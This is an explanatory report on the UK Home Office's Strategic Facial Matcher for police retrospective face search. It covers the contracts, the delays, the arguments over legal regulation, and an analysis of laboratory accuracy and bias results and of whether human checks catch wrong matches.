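# The Home Office Strategic Facial Matcher and national police facial search in the United Kingdom

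## What is being built, who supplies it and how far it has got

The Strategic Facial Matcher is a national face-search system that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, is building for the police. Officers will be able to submit a picture of an unknown person and search stored photographs for the same face. The system is to replace the existing face search in the Police National Database (PND), the intelligence database that UK forces share. Official papers mostly call the project Strategic Facial Matching (SFM) and its result a "national facial matching service". The project is part of Home Office Biometrics (HOB), the programme that runs fingerprint, DNA and face matching for police, immigration and passports.

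British police use facial recognition in three ways. In retrospective facial recognition (RFR), they search stored images after an event for a face from CCTV, a phone or another recording. In operator-initiated facial recognition (OIFR), an officer photographs a person with a phone and searches for the face on the spot. In live facial recognition (LFR), cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. The Strategic Facial Matcher is mainly for RFR and may also serve OIFR. The LFR vans and cameras that attract most of the publicity are a different system.

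### How a face search works today

A search begins with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. The government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) lists CCTV, mobile phones, dashcams, video doorbells and social media as the usual sources. Face-matching software converts the face into a template, a string of numbers that encodes its features. Two pictures of one person should produce similar templates, even if the lighting or haircut differs. The software compares the probe's template with those of the custody images on the PND, the photographs that police take of people they arrest, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It discards images that score below a set threshold and returns the rest as a list of candidates, with the most similar first.

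Lowering the threshold makes a search less likely to miss the right face, but it also produces a longer list with more wrong faces in it. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the body through which chief constables coordinate.

A specially trained operator then compares the candidates with the probe by eye and decides whether any of them is a possible match. If one is, the operator passes it to the investigating officer, who looks again and weighs it against the rest of the case. Both must treat the match as intelligence rather than evidence, so officers need to make further enquiries before they act on it. Some investigators did not know this, according to a November 2026 inspection report covered in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

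*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reports that the PND has offered face search since 2014 and holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Searches rose 82% in one year, from 138,720 in 2023 to 252,798 in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police ask for more funds as it expands facial recognition use*. By the end of 2025 forces were running more than 25,000 searches a month, equivalent to more than 300,000 a year. That figure excludes forces that also have a local search system.

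The software behind these searches comes from Cognitec, a German company. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK measurement institute that tested it for the Home Office, identifies the product as FaceVACS-DBScan ID, version 5.5. The PND's search algorithm was updated in 2021, and Home Office tests the following year showed seven times as many correct matches as before, according to Wilding and Boffey. Cognitec has since released version 5.9. Its marketing manager, Elke Oberg, told Biometric Update that the later upgrades improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). This is a supplier's claim about its own product, but it means that some of the bias the laboratory measured in the PND may come from the age of the software, and that the Home Office could have tried a newer version from the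 same company while it waited for the replacement.

### The parts of the new system

In a July 2023 notice to suppliers, the Home Office (2023) described Strategic Facial Matching as "an infrastructure, software delivery and data migration project". The project has three main technical parts.

The first part is the matching algorithm, which procurement papers call "matcher engine software". It makes the templates and computes the scores. The second is the matcher platform on which the algorithm runs, made up of computing infrastructure and software called the Matcher Service Bus. The bus processes each request, applies the workflow rules and connects to the matching engine the request needs, since the platform handles fingerprints as well as faces. The third is the Biometrics Services Gateway, which HOB designed, built and manages in-house. The gateway links HOB's systems to one another and,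 through application programming interfaces (APIs, the agreed formats in which one program sends requests to another), to outside users, including police forces, passport and immigration staff, and foreign governments that exchange biometric data with the UK.

In outline, a search on the new system would therefore start with a force's own software sending the probe image to the gateway, which would pass it to the platform. The platform would call the algorithm, and the candidates would return by the same route to a trained operator. The Home Office should be able to change the algorithm without every force rebuilding its software. The design also puts police, immigration and passport matching on shared infrastructure, but law and policy determine whether police may search passport and immigration photographs.

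The "data migration" in the notice is itself a large job. One company's algorithm cannot normally read another's templates, so the new algorithm has to re-encode the custody images before anyone can search them.

### Why the gateway matters for phone searches

The Home Office's *Strategic Facial Matching API and associated Services* (2024) gives the clearest official account of the link between the project and officers' phones. The notice, published on 27 June 2024, invited police software suppliers and forces' IT departments to an online workshop. Since 2018 the gateway has carried a mobile fingerprint check, which lets an officer take a fingerprint with a mobile device and search for it immediately. In mid-2024, 35 local police forces and Immigration Enforcement used this service, each through an app it had built or bought and connected to the gateway.

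Face searches could be sent by the same route. Officers already have smartphones with cameras, and their apps already connect to the gateway. The remaining work is to adapt the interface, which was the subject of the workshop. The Home Office also said that OIFR was among the police's priority requirements for facial recognition.

By then, trials of other software were under way. UKAuthority's *Police chiefs back use of facial recognition app* describes one in South Wales, Gwent and Cheshire that used NeoFace, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. In January 2025 a HOB official told the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office, that an OIFR app was in development and that probably no more than six forces would be early adopters (minutes, BFEG 2025).

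Since then the Home Office has become more guarded. It told Wilding and Dathan (2026), in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, that it had no plans to roll out OIFR nationally and that the decision was up to individual forces. But the article cites NPCC meeting papers showing that the department had repeatedly discussed with forces a possible national roll-out through Strategic Facial Matching. It also quotes a February 2026 Home Office report that describes the new service as having "the ability to support operator-initiated facial recognition searches on a national level".

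Both positions can be true, because the department can build the capability and leave each force to decide whether to use it. But if the apps and the connection are in place, the lack of a national plan will do little to slow adoption. Merseyside Police told the reporters that it had already used OIFR on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area. West Yorkshire Police's documents describe work with the Home Office to equip its officers, with deployment "anticipated" in 2026, though the force said it had set no date. Thames Valley Police has also explored the technology.

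### The contracts

The Home Office has been buying the parts of this system since 2017. The order of the purchases is easy to confuse because two of them, for different parts, were from the same supplier, IDEMIA.

The Home Office first advertised for face-matching software in August 2017, at an estimated £4.6 million excluding VAT (Home Office, 2017). The software was to be used first for law enforcement, with the option of extending it to other central government bodies later. Bidders who reached the second stage had to submit their software for accuracy tests. The contract was to last five years, with extensions up to eight, and the notice on the government's Contracts Finder site gives the planned dates as 31 May 2018 to 30 May 2026 (Home Office, 2017). Under that plan, the contract would have ended, even with all extensions, seven months before the earliest date forces can now expect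 to use the new service.

It is unclear who won the 2017 competition. Stotles' *IT services*, a copy of the award notice on a site that republishes public tenders, records that the Home Office had selected a supplier but gives neither a name nor a price. There appears to be no public award notice naming IDEMIA, a French biometrics company, as the supplier of the face algorithm. According to an undated notice from techUK, the technology industry's trade association, HOB was looking to buy face-matching software through a Crown Commercial Service framework, a standing arrangement with approved suppliers. IDEMIA may therefore have won the 2017 competition, or the Home Office may have chosen it in a later purchase.

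IDEMIA is the supplier. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) evaluated "the Idemia facial recognition algorithm which will be used by" the Strategic Facial Matching service, and Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* identifies it as the company's MBSS algorithm. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey in December 2025 that the department had already procured the new algorithm. The Home Office has not published the price or the length of the contract.

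The better-known IDEMIA contract is a separate five-year award from HOB for a fingerprint matching service, announced in June 2018 (IDEMIA, 2018). The two contracts are easy to confuse because the fingerprint service also runs on MBSS, which can match fingerprints, faces and irises, according to Biometric Update's *IDEMIA awarded fingerprint contract by UK Home Office Biometrics Programme*. The date and terms of the 2018 award give no information about the face algorithm.

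The platform came next. The tender notice, the Home Office's *Biometrics Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2022), put its value at an estimated £49.8 million excluding VAT. The department received two tenders and on 28 June 2023 gave the contract to IBM, which took over from Fujitsu, according to ID Tech Wire. The initial term runs to 27 June 2028, and the Home Office can extend it by up to three years. The work has five stages:

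1. IBM takes over the existing platform, including the search that compares finger marks from crime scenes with stored prints.
2. The other police fingerprint searches move to the platform, and the old algorithm in IDENT1, the national police fingerprint system, retires.
3. The immigration collection of fingerprints and faces moves across. This stage puts the face algorithm on the platform.
4. The passport collection follows, with those of the EU Settlement Scheme and the newer border and immigration system.
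5. Police get facial matching.

The police service therefore comes last, and the Home Office describes the third stage as an "enabler" for it. The police were the first intended users of the face software in 2017, but by 2022 the immigration service was due to receive it before them.

IBM's contract is worth £54,716,457 excluding VAT, or £65,659,748 including it. In its award notice of 21 July 2023, the Home Office (2023) mislabelled the larger figure as excluding VAT, which it corrected four days later (Home Office, 2023). In the trade press, UKAuthority reported a five-year contract worth £65.6 million with options for three more years. That also overstates the yearly cost, because the £54.7 million already covers all the extensions, according to the Contracts Finder entry (Home Office, 2023). Spread evenly over eight years, the contract comes to about £6.8 million a year excluding VAT,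 and it covers fingerprint, immigration and passport matching as well as the police face search.

The government most recently promised £26 million, in its police reform white paper of January 2026, to develop and deliver a national facial recognition system. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) lists this separately from £11.6 million for live facial recognition (LFR). Nobody has published a breakdown showing whether any of the £26 million will go to IBM or IDEMIA under their existing contracts, so adding it to IBM's £54.7 million would not give a reliable total for the project.

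### A timetable that has slipped

According to the June 2024 notice, the project would begin in spring 2024 with a "foundational Minimum Viable Product" for RFR, a first working version with only the essential functions. The Home Office published the notice after spring had ended, but the wording leaves unclear whether this version had been delivered. Even if it had, it had not replaced Cognitec's software, which forces were still using to search the PND in December 2025. According to that month's factsheet, police would test the new algorithm in their own work in early 2026.

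Early 2026 also passed without the IDEMIA algorithm reaching police forces. On 10 March the Home Office was asked in a parliamentary question when it would. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, replied on 25 March that police would test the new service operationally "in the coming months" and that an evaluation would then inform decisions about rolling it out (Jones, 2026, *Police*). This at least formally made the roll-out depend on the evaluation, but she gave no date. Most of her reply covered a coming inspection of RFR, the human checks on PND results and the NPCC's responsibility for the threshold.

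On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), that the new algorithm will be available for forces to roll out from 2027. The announcement refers to independent testing, presumably the laboratory's work from 2025, but gives no results from the operational test and does not mention the evaluation. The Home Office seems to have published neither the results nor the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell how the test went or whether it took place on the scale that Jones's answer implied. The department's claims about bias have also become stronger. In March it said the laboratory's tests had shown that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias", which is a claim about particular thresholds. In November it described the algorithm as "without bias" and did not mention settings.

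The slip from spring 2024 to the start of 2027 is more than two and a half years, though this somewhat overstates the delay because a first version need not be one that every force can use. The Home Office did not explain the delay in the factsheet, in Jones's answer or in the November announcement. The order of IBM's stages suggests one possible cause. The police service needed the face algorithm on the platform, and that step was part of the immigration migration, so any trouble there would have delayed the police service too. This is a guess based on the contract, and no official has confirmed it.

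HOB's end date has also moved. In September 2023 an official told the ethics group that the programme had agreement to continue until March 2026, according to BFEG's minutes. By January 2025 the closing date was December 2026, after which HOB would become a permanent biometric service that no longer needed a new business case for funding each year. If that plan holds, the programme that built the Strategic Facial Matcher will close just before the first forces can adopt it. The matcher will be "available to roll out", so forces can set their own pace, and the Home Office has announced no date on which face search on the PND will end. For some time after January 2027, some forces may therefore search with IDEMIA's algorithm while others still use Cognitec's.

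## What supporters, critics and oversight bodies argue

Most of the public argument about police face search took place in a ten-week consultation that the Home Office opened on 4 December 2025 on a new law for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. Much of the argument was about live cameras, and respondents who discussed stored images were mostly referring to the existing searches rather than the Strategic Facial Matcher. Their views on retrospective search also apply to the matcher, because it will do the same job as the search it replaces.

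### Build it now

The Home Office wants police to use more facial recognition and believes a new law would help them do so. Jones (2025), in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, called facial recognition a "powerful and effective tool" and said the government wanted to support its adoption with clearer rules. In November 2026 the Home Office said the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year.

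The main benefit the department claims for searching stored images is speed. The October 2023 version of its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* cites a South Wales Police study, which found that an identification takes around fourteen days without face search and typically minutes with it. The factsheet also describes individual cases, including a murder in a Coventry nightclub. Police searched the PND with pictures that a member of the public had taken inside, and quickly matched them to a known man. They found the victim's blood on his clothing, and he is serving a life sentence.

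The South Wales figure is weak evidence. It is a police force's finding about its own tool, and the factsheet does not give the method, the number of cases or the definition of an identification. If the study counted only the searches that found the right person, it left out those that found nobody or the wrong person. The figure also compares face search with no face search. Every force can already search the PND, so even if the figure is right, forces already have most of that saving, and it shows little about what a new matcher would add.

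In April 2026 Jones told Parliament that the Home Office had not formally assessed how effective facial recognition cameras are compared with traditional policing methods. She promised an impact assessment alongside the new legislation, which may provide better evidence. She was answering a question about live cameras, but searches of stored images need the same comparison.

The better argument for the matcher is that the current algorithm is worse. The National Physical Laboratory found bias in the Cognitec software that police now use, so anyone who objects to that bias has a reason to want the software replaced soon. In December 2025 Jones said the government had already acted on the laboratory's findings, and the new algorithm is the government's main remedy. On this view, delaying the matcher protects nobody, because police would keep searching with the old software.

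That argument holds only if the old search must continue unchanged in the meantime. Chief constables could suspend it or raise its threshold, though a higher threshold would miss more suspects. The argument also assumes that forces will use the new algorithm at the settings where it tested well.

Some supporters add that software recognises faces better than people do. One peer told the House of Lords on 9 December 2025 that it was "far better than any individual", according to Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology*. The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, agreed and said that a retrospective match is not usually the only evidence in a case. But this claim about software somewhat weakens the Home Office's assurance that a trained operator checks every match. If people are worse than the software at comparing faces, the operator may miss its mistakes, and further enquiries have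 to catch them. Bot Mutiny reports that inspectors have since found that some investigators did not always make enough of these enquiries.

### Permit it under a specific law

Several official bodies accept that police should have facial recognition but think the present law inadequate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), in *Facial Recognition Technology*, a letter to the Home Secretary dated 19 March, acknowledged the technology's potential value for the rights of victims of crime. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, put most of its concerns as questions rather than demands. Five of them bear on the matcher:

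- Are police outside the pilot still using the old algorithm, and when will the new one be fully in place?
- May forces use the new algorithm only at settings with no significant bias, or at any setting?
- How does the Home Office keep track of arrests that follow a wrong identification, and how many have there been?
- When will the new law come, and will it be part of a wider police bill?
- What resources will the new regulator have?

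The committee also asked whether the wider use of live facial recognition should wait for the new law, and wanted answers by 13 April. Jones wrote to it about facial recognition on 11 May, four weeks late, in a letter that the committee published as *Correspondence from the Minister of State for Policing Crime* (2026). Later announcements settled two of the points about timing. The King's Speech in May put the new framework in a Police Reform Bill, and in November the Home Office said the roll-out would start in 2027.

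Ministers partly share the committee's view of the law. Jones had told it that the current framework was "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". Yet Lord Hanson told peers that police already had "an established legal basis", according to Hansard's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, made the same argument to a Lords committee in July 2026. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reports that she wanted new legislation for consistency across 43 forces. These positions are compatible, because a law can be valid and still be hard to follow. But they allow the technology to spread before Parliament has voted on the rules, which was the committee's concern.

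The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner wants substantial changes to the law. Webster (2026), in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, proposed making it an offence to use these technologies except as the statute allows. His model is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs interception and other state surveillance. He would reserve intrusive uses for "very serious offences" and require an independent regulator to approve high-risk uses in advance. He also wants independent evaluations before and during use, including tests both in a laboratory and in real policing conditions.

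Webster has a practical reason for wanting a strong regulator. Biometric Update's *UK BSCC notes police biometrics procurement 'issues,' welcomes centralization* reports that he knows of several forces that have bought or are seeking to buy biometric and AI tools they do not seem to him to fully understand. This is also an argument for a national matcher, since a force that uses one does not need to choose its own algorithm, though it would still need to know how to interpret the results.

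The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) would similarly allow these technologies only for preventing or detecting serious harm, under an adequately funded regulator with powers to compel information and seek injunctions. It would let police search passport, immigration and driving licence photographs only exceptionally, as a last resort and with independent approval. The data protection regulator, the ICO, is more permissive in tone. *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports responsible police use and asks that data protection law stay central.

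Jonathan Hall KC, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, agreed in his *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* that current law gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence. But he urged caution about a single detailed statute while basic questions remain open, such as how to categorise the new techniques and how far analysing people's online data intrudes on their privacy. He also warned that regulation could stifle police use of tools that many people take for granted at work, such as AI. He would let an expert regulator grant provisional permission for new technologies and review it later, whereas Webster would ban any activity outside the statute until Parliament had debated it. Their disagreement matters more for voice or gait recognition than for the matcher, because police have searched stored faces for more than a decade and Parliament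 knows well enough what it would be regulating.

Hall also doubts that the Information Commissioner should be the single regulator. He argues that more than privacy is at stake, because a camera can make people feel watched even when it records nothing.

All of these proposals except the ICO's depend heavily on the new regulator, and the history of Webster's own office shows why that is risky. The previous government proposed closing the office in 2022 but eventually dropped the plan. The post of Biometrics Commissioner later stood empty for a significant period, and applications piled up because nobody else could legally decide them. Webster therefore wants the law to let deputies act for the new regulator. Deputies could cover a vacancy but would not make up for a small budget, and both he and the Joint Committee raised the question of resources. He supported the government's plan when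 it appeared in November but still wanted lawmakers to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

### Stop it or narrowly limit it

Facial recognition interferes with the right to privacy, and human rights law permits that only where it is necessary in a democratic society. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), by the civil liberties organisation Liberty, argues that "necessity is not the same thing as utility". On that reasoning, the Home Office's argument about speed may not justify a search, even if the South Wales figure is correct.

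Campaigners also object that the database still holds many custody images of innocent people, although the High Court held in 2012 that police could not lawfully keep them indefinitely. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, puts the number in the hundreds of thousands, while Liberty speaks of millions. Every search of the PND includes these people's faces and could match one of them by mistake. Campaigners are also concerned about protests. According to Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, police can keep footage of demonstrations for anything from 31 days to 50 years. Someone who attends a march cannot know who will search the footage for their face, or when.

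These groups do not all want the same thing. Statewatch, which monitors state power and civil liberties in Europe, comes closest to rejecting the technology itself. It called for an immediate stop to police use of biometric technologies and argued that no legal framework could ever be adequate. But in the same submission it allowed for use in "very specific circumstances" and asked, at a minimum, for a halt until auditors have examined how forces handle personal data.

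Big Brother Watch would ban live facial recognition but allow retrospective search, the kind the matcher performs, for people suspected of "qualifying offences". This statutory list of sexual, violent, terrorism and burglary offences also governs how long police may keep DNA and fingerprints. Liberty accepted the same list for retrospective search, though it regretted that the government had not asked whether police should use these technologies at all. Both groups therefore object to the present rules on retrospective search rather than to the technology.

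Big Brother Watch and Liberty differed on who should approve a search. Big Brother Watch wanted an independent body to authorise any search using a picture the police did not take, such as CCTV or doorbell footage. If most of the roughly 25,000 searches a month use such pictures, the body would have to rule on several hundred a day. Liberty conceded that independent authorisation was not feasible for retrospective search.

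By June 2026, eleven organisations, including Liberty, Statewatch, JUSTICE and the Ada Lovelace Institute, had signed a common list of demands, Big Brother Watch's *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* (2026). They presented it as the "minimum, necessary" protection and acknowledged that many of them thought the technology an unacceptable risk in many contexts, so signing does not imply approval. This is especially true of Statewatch, which had warned in January against copying EU law, because the joint statement describes its limits as comparable to the European ones.

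For retrospective search, the signatories would require police to:

- search only for adults suspected of a qualifying offence who could reasonably expect at least four years in prison;
- search only custody images that they hold lawfully, and never passport, driving licence or digital ID photographs;
- try less intrusive methods first, such as house-to-house enquiries or a public appeal;
- record the reasons for each search, and publish the thresholds and outcomes every quarter, including wrong identifications.

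They want these rules in the statute because a government can easily amend a code of practice. Webster would put the principles in the statute and leave the details of each technology to codes.

The groups compromised to reach their joint position. In February JUSTICE had accepted passport searches as a last resort, but in June it signed a call for a complete ban on them. Big Brother Watch had wanted police to search only "known offenders", a smaller group than everyone with a custody image, since many people who are arrested are never convicted. The joint list also omits its demand for independent approval of individual retrospective searches.

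The four-year rule is the hardest to apply because police would have to predict the sentence of someone they have not identified. Sentences depend partly on previous convictions, which officers cannot look up without a name. Liberty's earlier proposal avoids this problem by basing the test on the offence alone. Limiting searches to suspects would also stop police from using retrospective search to identify a missing person or a body, a use the Home Office factsheet mentions. The same signatories would allow live cameras to look for high-risk missing people but do not explain why the less intrusive method should have the stricter rule.

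Supporters, critics and oversight bodies disagree about two things. The first is whether a better algorithm and human checks will keep police from arresting the wrong person. The second is which photographs police may search, for which offences, and who can stop them. Reducing errors could make the second dispute more pressing. A perfectly accurate matcher would satisfy much of the Joint Committee's concern about bias, but Liberty would still oppose its use on passport photographs, and police would have more reason to ask for access to those photographs.

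## Whether the new algorithm and human checks prevent wrongful identification

A face search leads police to the wrong person only if the software returns a wrong face and people then accept it. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The tests excluded human checks, so the error rates apply only to the software. HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, reported in November 2026 on how police use the software's search results.

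### How the laboratory tested the two algorithms

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software that police use now, and its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the replacement. Both algorithms searched with the same photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Of the volunteers, 98 were Asian, 111 were Black, 168 were white, and the rest had mixed or other backgrounds.

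The photographs were custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies; none were CCTV stills. Volunteers could wear sunglasses or a sunhat in some of them, but the whole face had to be in the picture and in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The database held about 180,000 real custody images from the Metropolitan Police, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men.

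The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a reference picture in the database. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of these searches that returned the right person. It ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers who had no picture in the database, so any face returned was wrong. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of these searches that returned at least one face.

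### What the old algorithm gets wrong

Cognitec's software is good at finding people who are in the database. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. It is weaker when the person is absent, because it can return someone else, and how often it does so depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, it returned no wrong faces but missed 8% of the people it should have found. At 0.80, it missed 1% and returned someone in 2.7% of searches for absent people. At 0.70, it returned someone in 32.6% of those searches.

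The errors also varied widely by ethnicity and sex. At 0.80, the FPIR (the share of searches for absent people that returned a false result) was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so most of the false results the laboratory found for Black people were in searches for women.

How far an officer should trust a result also depends on what share of the people police search for are in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black people, only 100 of whom have a custody image. At 0.80 the software would find about 99 of the 100, and would return wrong faces in about 50 of the other 900 searches. About a third of the searches that produced a result would then show only the wrong people. If 900 of the 1,000 people had a custody image, that proportion would be below 1%. Police cannot easily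 work out what share of the people they search for are in the database, because they never learn who some of those people are.

The person at risk from a false result is someone in the database who looks like the person in the probe image, usually of the same ethnicity and sex. To estimate who these people would be, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in recent years. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men made up 27% of the top wrong candidates and Black women 9%, though they were about 7% and 1% of those arrested. The real proportions will differ, because the test database contained as many Black women as white men and the police database almost certainly does not.

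The laboratory did not name the threshold that police use, but the published figures narrow it down. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test gives a TPIR of over 99% at the police's operational setting, and in the laboratory's figures the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If police use a threshold in that range, the 9.9% figure for Black women is close to the best case, at least on the test data. The department's statement that the algorithm is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances" makes the problem sound smaller than that.

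### How much better the new algorithm is

IDEMIA's algorithm put the right person first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score it gave to a right match was 3981, and the highest it gave to a wrong face was 3051. Any threshold between 3052 and 3981 therefore gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group. (The two companies use different scales, so these numbers cannot be compared with Cognitec's.)

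The algorithm also did well at looser settings. The table compares the two algorithms' FPIRs at thresholds where their overall rates were similar, and also shows IDEMIA's best range.

| People searched for | Cognitec at 0.80 | IDEMIA at 2212 | IDEMIA at 3052–3981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 0% |
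| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |

With Cognitec's software, the false positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. With IDEMIA's at a threshold of 2212, it was less than twice as high. The gap narrowed partly because the rate for white people rose, but the rates for Asian and Black people also fell. This is strong evidence that the new algorithm is fairer, and replacing the old one should reduce the number of innocent people who turn up in police searches.

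The laboratory's test does not justify the Home Office's November description of the algorithm as "without bias". The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, but a real difference may not reach significance in a small test. At a threshold of 2010, for example, the false positive identification rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory did not find the variation by ethnicity and sex significant, but the test included only 60 Black women.

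### What a measured zero means

The true FPIR may be above zero even when a test records 0%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent searches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* searches without an error, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. For 3,914 searches, that limit is about 0.08%, or roughly one search in 1,300.

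That limit is too low because the searches were not independent. The laboratory used several pictures of each volunteer, and a person who resembles someone in the database in one picture will tend to in the others. At the threshold where IDEMIA's FPIR was 5%, the standard error was 0.6 percentage points, whereas 3,914 independent searches would have given 0.35. The test was therefore equivalent to about 1,300 independent searches, which raises the limit to roughly 0.2%. The same calculation for Black women gives about 2%. The true rate may well be far lower, but a result of zero in this test is not enough to establish that.

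The scores are a better reason for optimism. IDEMIA's overall FPIR was 10% at a threshold of 1860, 5% at 2010, 2% at 2212 and 1% at 2343, so it halved about every 145 points. If that pattern continued up to 3500, in the middle of the best range, the rate would be around 0.004%, or one search in 25,000.

### A larger database and poorer pictures

The police database holds some 19 million custody images, about 100 times as many as the 180,000 in the test database. Every extra face is another chance of a close resemblance, so the rate of false results grows roughly in proportion to the number of images, as long as false results are rare. Computer Weekly reported that in an earlier laboratory test of NEC's software, the false match rate was one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 images and one in 6,000 with 10,000. NIST, the US standards institute, has also found that larger databases tend to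 produce higher scores for wrong faces, because they contain more similar people.

On that basis, IDEMIA's estimated rate at 3500 would rise from 0.004% to about 0.4%, or four searches in 1,000. The highest score for a wrong match would rise from 3051 to about 4000, above the lowest score for a correct match in the test. The range in which the algorithm made no errors could therefore disappear in the full police database, even with good photographs. These figures are rough because they extend a pattern well beyond the scores the laboratory observed and assume that the extra faces resemble the probe as often as those in the test did.

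The test may exaggerate the gap in error rates between groups, because the make-up of the database also affects errors. About 30,000 of the test images showed Black women. If the police database follows the arrest figures the laboratory used, it contains around 190,000 images of Black women, about six times as many as the test, and more than 400 times as many images of white men. Wrong candidates mostly come from the same group as the probe, so the error rate should rise more for white men than for Black women in searches of the police database. Critics who apply the hundredfold difference in the Cognitec test to real searches are probably overstating it, although the difference is real.

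A blurred or badly lit picture of someone usually resembles their custody image less, so the right match gets a lower score and may fall below the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory warned that scores can change with image quality and that police may have to adjust the threshold. In the Cognitec test, a small extra face in the background of a picture could also cause a false match, and the testers had to mark the eyes by hand in some images. Bot Mutiny reports that auditors in the HMICFRS inspection found police users uploading blurred images and images with several faces.

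A new algorithm also cannot find people whose stored images it cannot read. Computer Weekly described a review which found that a "sizeable portion" of Police Scotland's custody images could not be searched on the PND because a software fault had saved them too small.

### Who chooses the threshold

The NPCC sets one PND threshold for all forces. Wilding and Boffey reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold and then reversed the decision. At the higher, fairer setting, the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces lobbied for the old setting.

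That fall is surprisingly large. In the laboratory, raising Cognitec's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the TPIR only from 99.0% to 91.9%, but in police use it removed three quarters of the results. Either many of the lost results were wrong, or police pictures are so much worse than the laboratory's that correct matches often get low scores, and probably both are true. If the lost results were mostly wrong, police lost little by raising the threshold and should have kept it there, but if they were mostly right, the laboratory's accuracy figures do not describe real police searches. Police could have checked a sample of the lost results against the outcome of each case before going back to the old setting.

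Forces will face the same pressure with the new algorithm. If a threshold of 3500 screens out too many matches from CCTV, they will want to lower it, and below 3052 the errors return. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the IDEMIA test refers only to "recommended settings", which the department will base on the laboratory's results and other evidence. Police can later consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". A national setting should stop a single force from lowering the threshold, but this wording does not stop police chiefs from lowering it together. The Joint Committee asked about biased settings, and forces may use them unless the new law or its codes prohibit this.

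### Whether people catch the mistakes

The Home Office's main answer to concerns about bias is that people make every decision. It wrote of the new service that "No decisions will be made by the algorithm". It said that, with the current service, users and investigators "always seek additional corroborative lines of enquiry". It also said that the police had reissued their training and guidance after the laboratory's findings, and were confident that these protected the public from the bias.

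HMICFRS then inspected how forces and the National Crime Agency use RFR. It counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Even if operators and investigators wrongly accepted a face in only one in 1,000 of the searches that returned a possible match, more than 200 people a year would come under suspicion by mistake.

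The inspectors found that the safeguards exist but do not always work. Some investigators misunderstood what a match is or made too few further enquiries. Bot Mutiny also reports a small number of cases in which officers "relied too heavily on RFR results", which led to "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office is right that a person is involved between a software match and an arrest, but it was wrong to imply that this person always checks the match.

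Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Southampton who used to advise police on facial recognition, said the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, but some investigators had accepted the computer's suggestions without question. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the NPCC, said police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately. In the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes, he did not dispute the findings.

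Even careful officers can find it hard to reject a wrong candidate, because the software chooses the most similar faces out of millions and the top one may look very much like the person in the picture. A larger database makes such lookalikes more common. The better algorithm should produce fewer wrong candidates, but those that remain may be the hardest to reject, and officers who rarely see the system make a mistake may check its results less carefully. Further enquiries, which some investigators skipped, are therefore a stronger safeguard than a second look at the face, because evidence such as an alibi or a phone record does not depend on facial resemblance.

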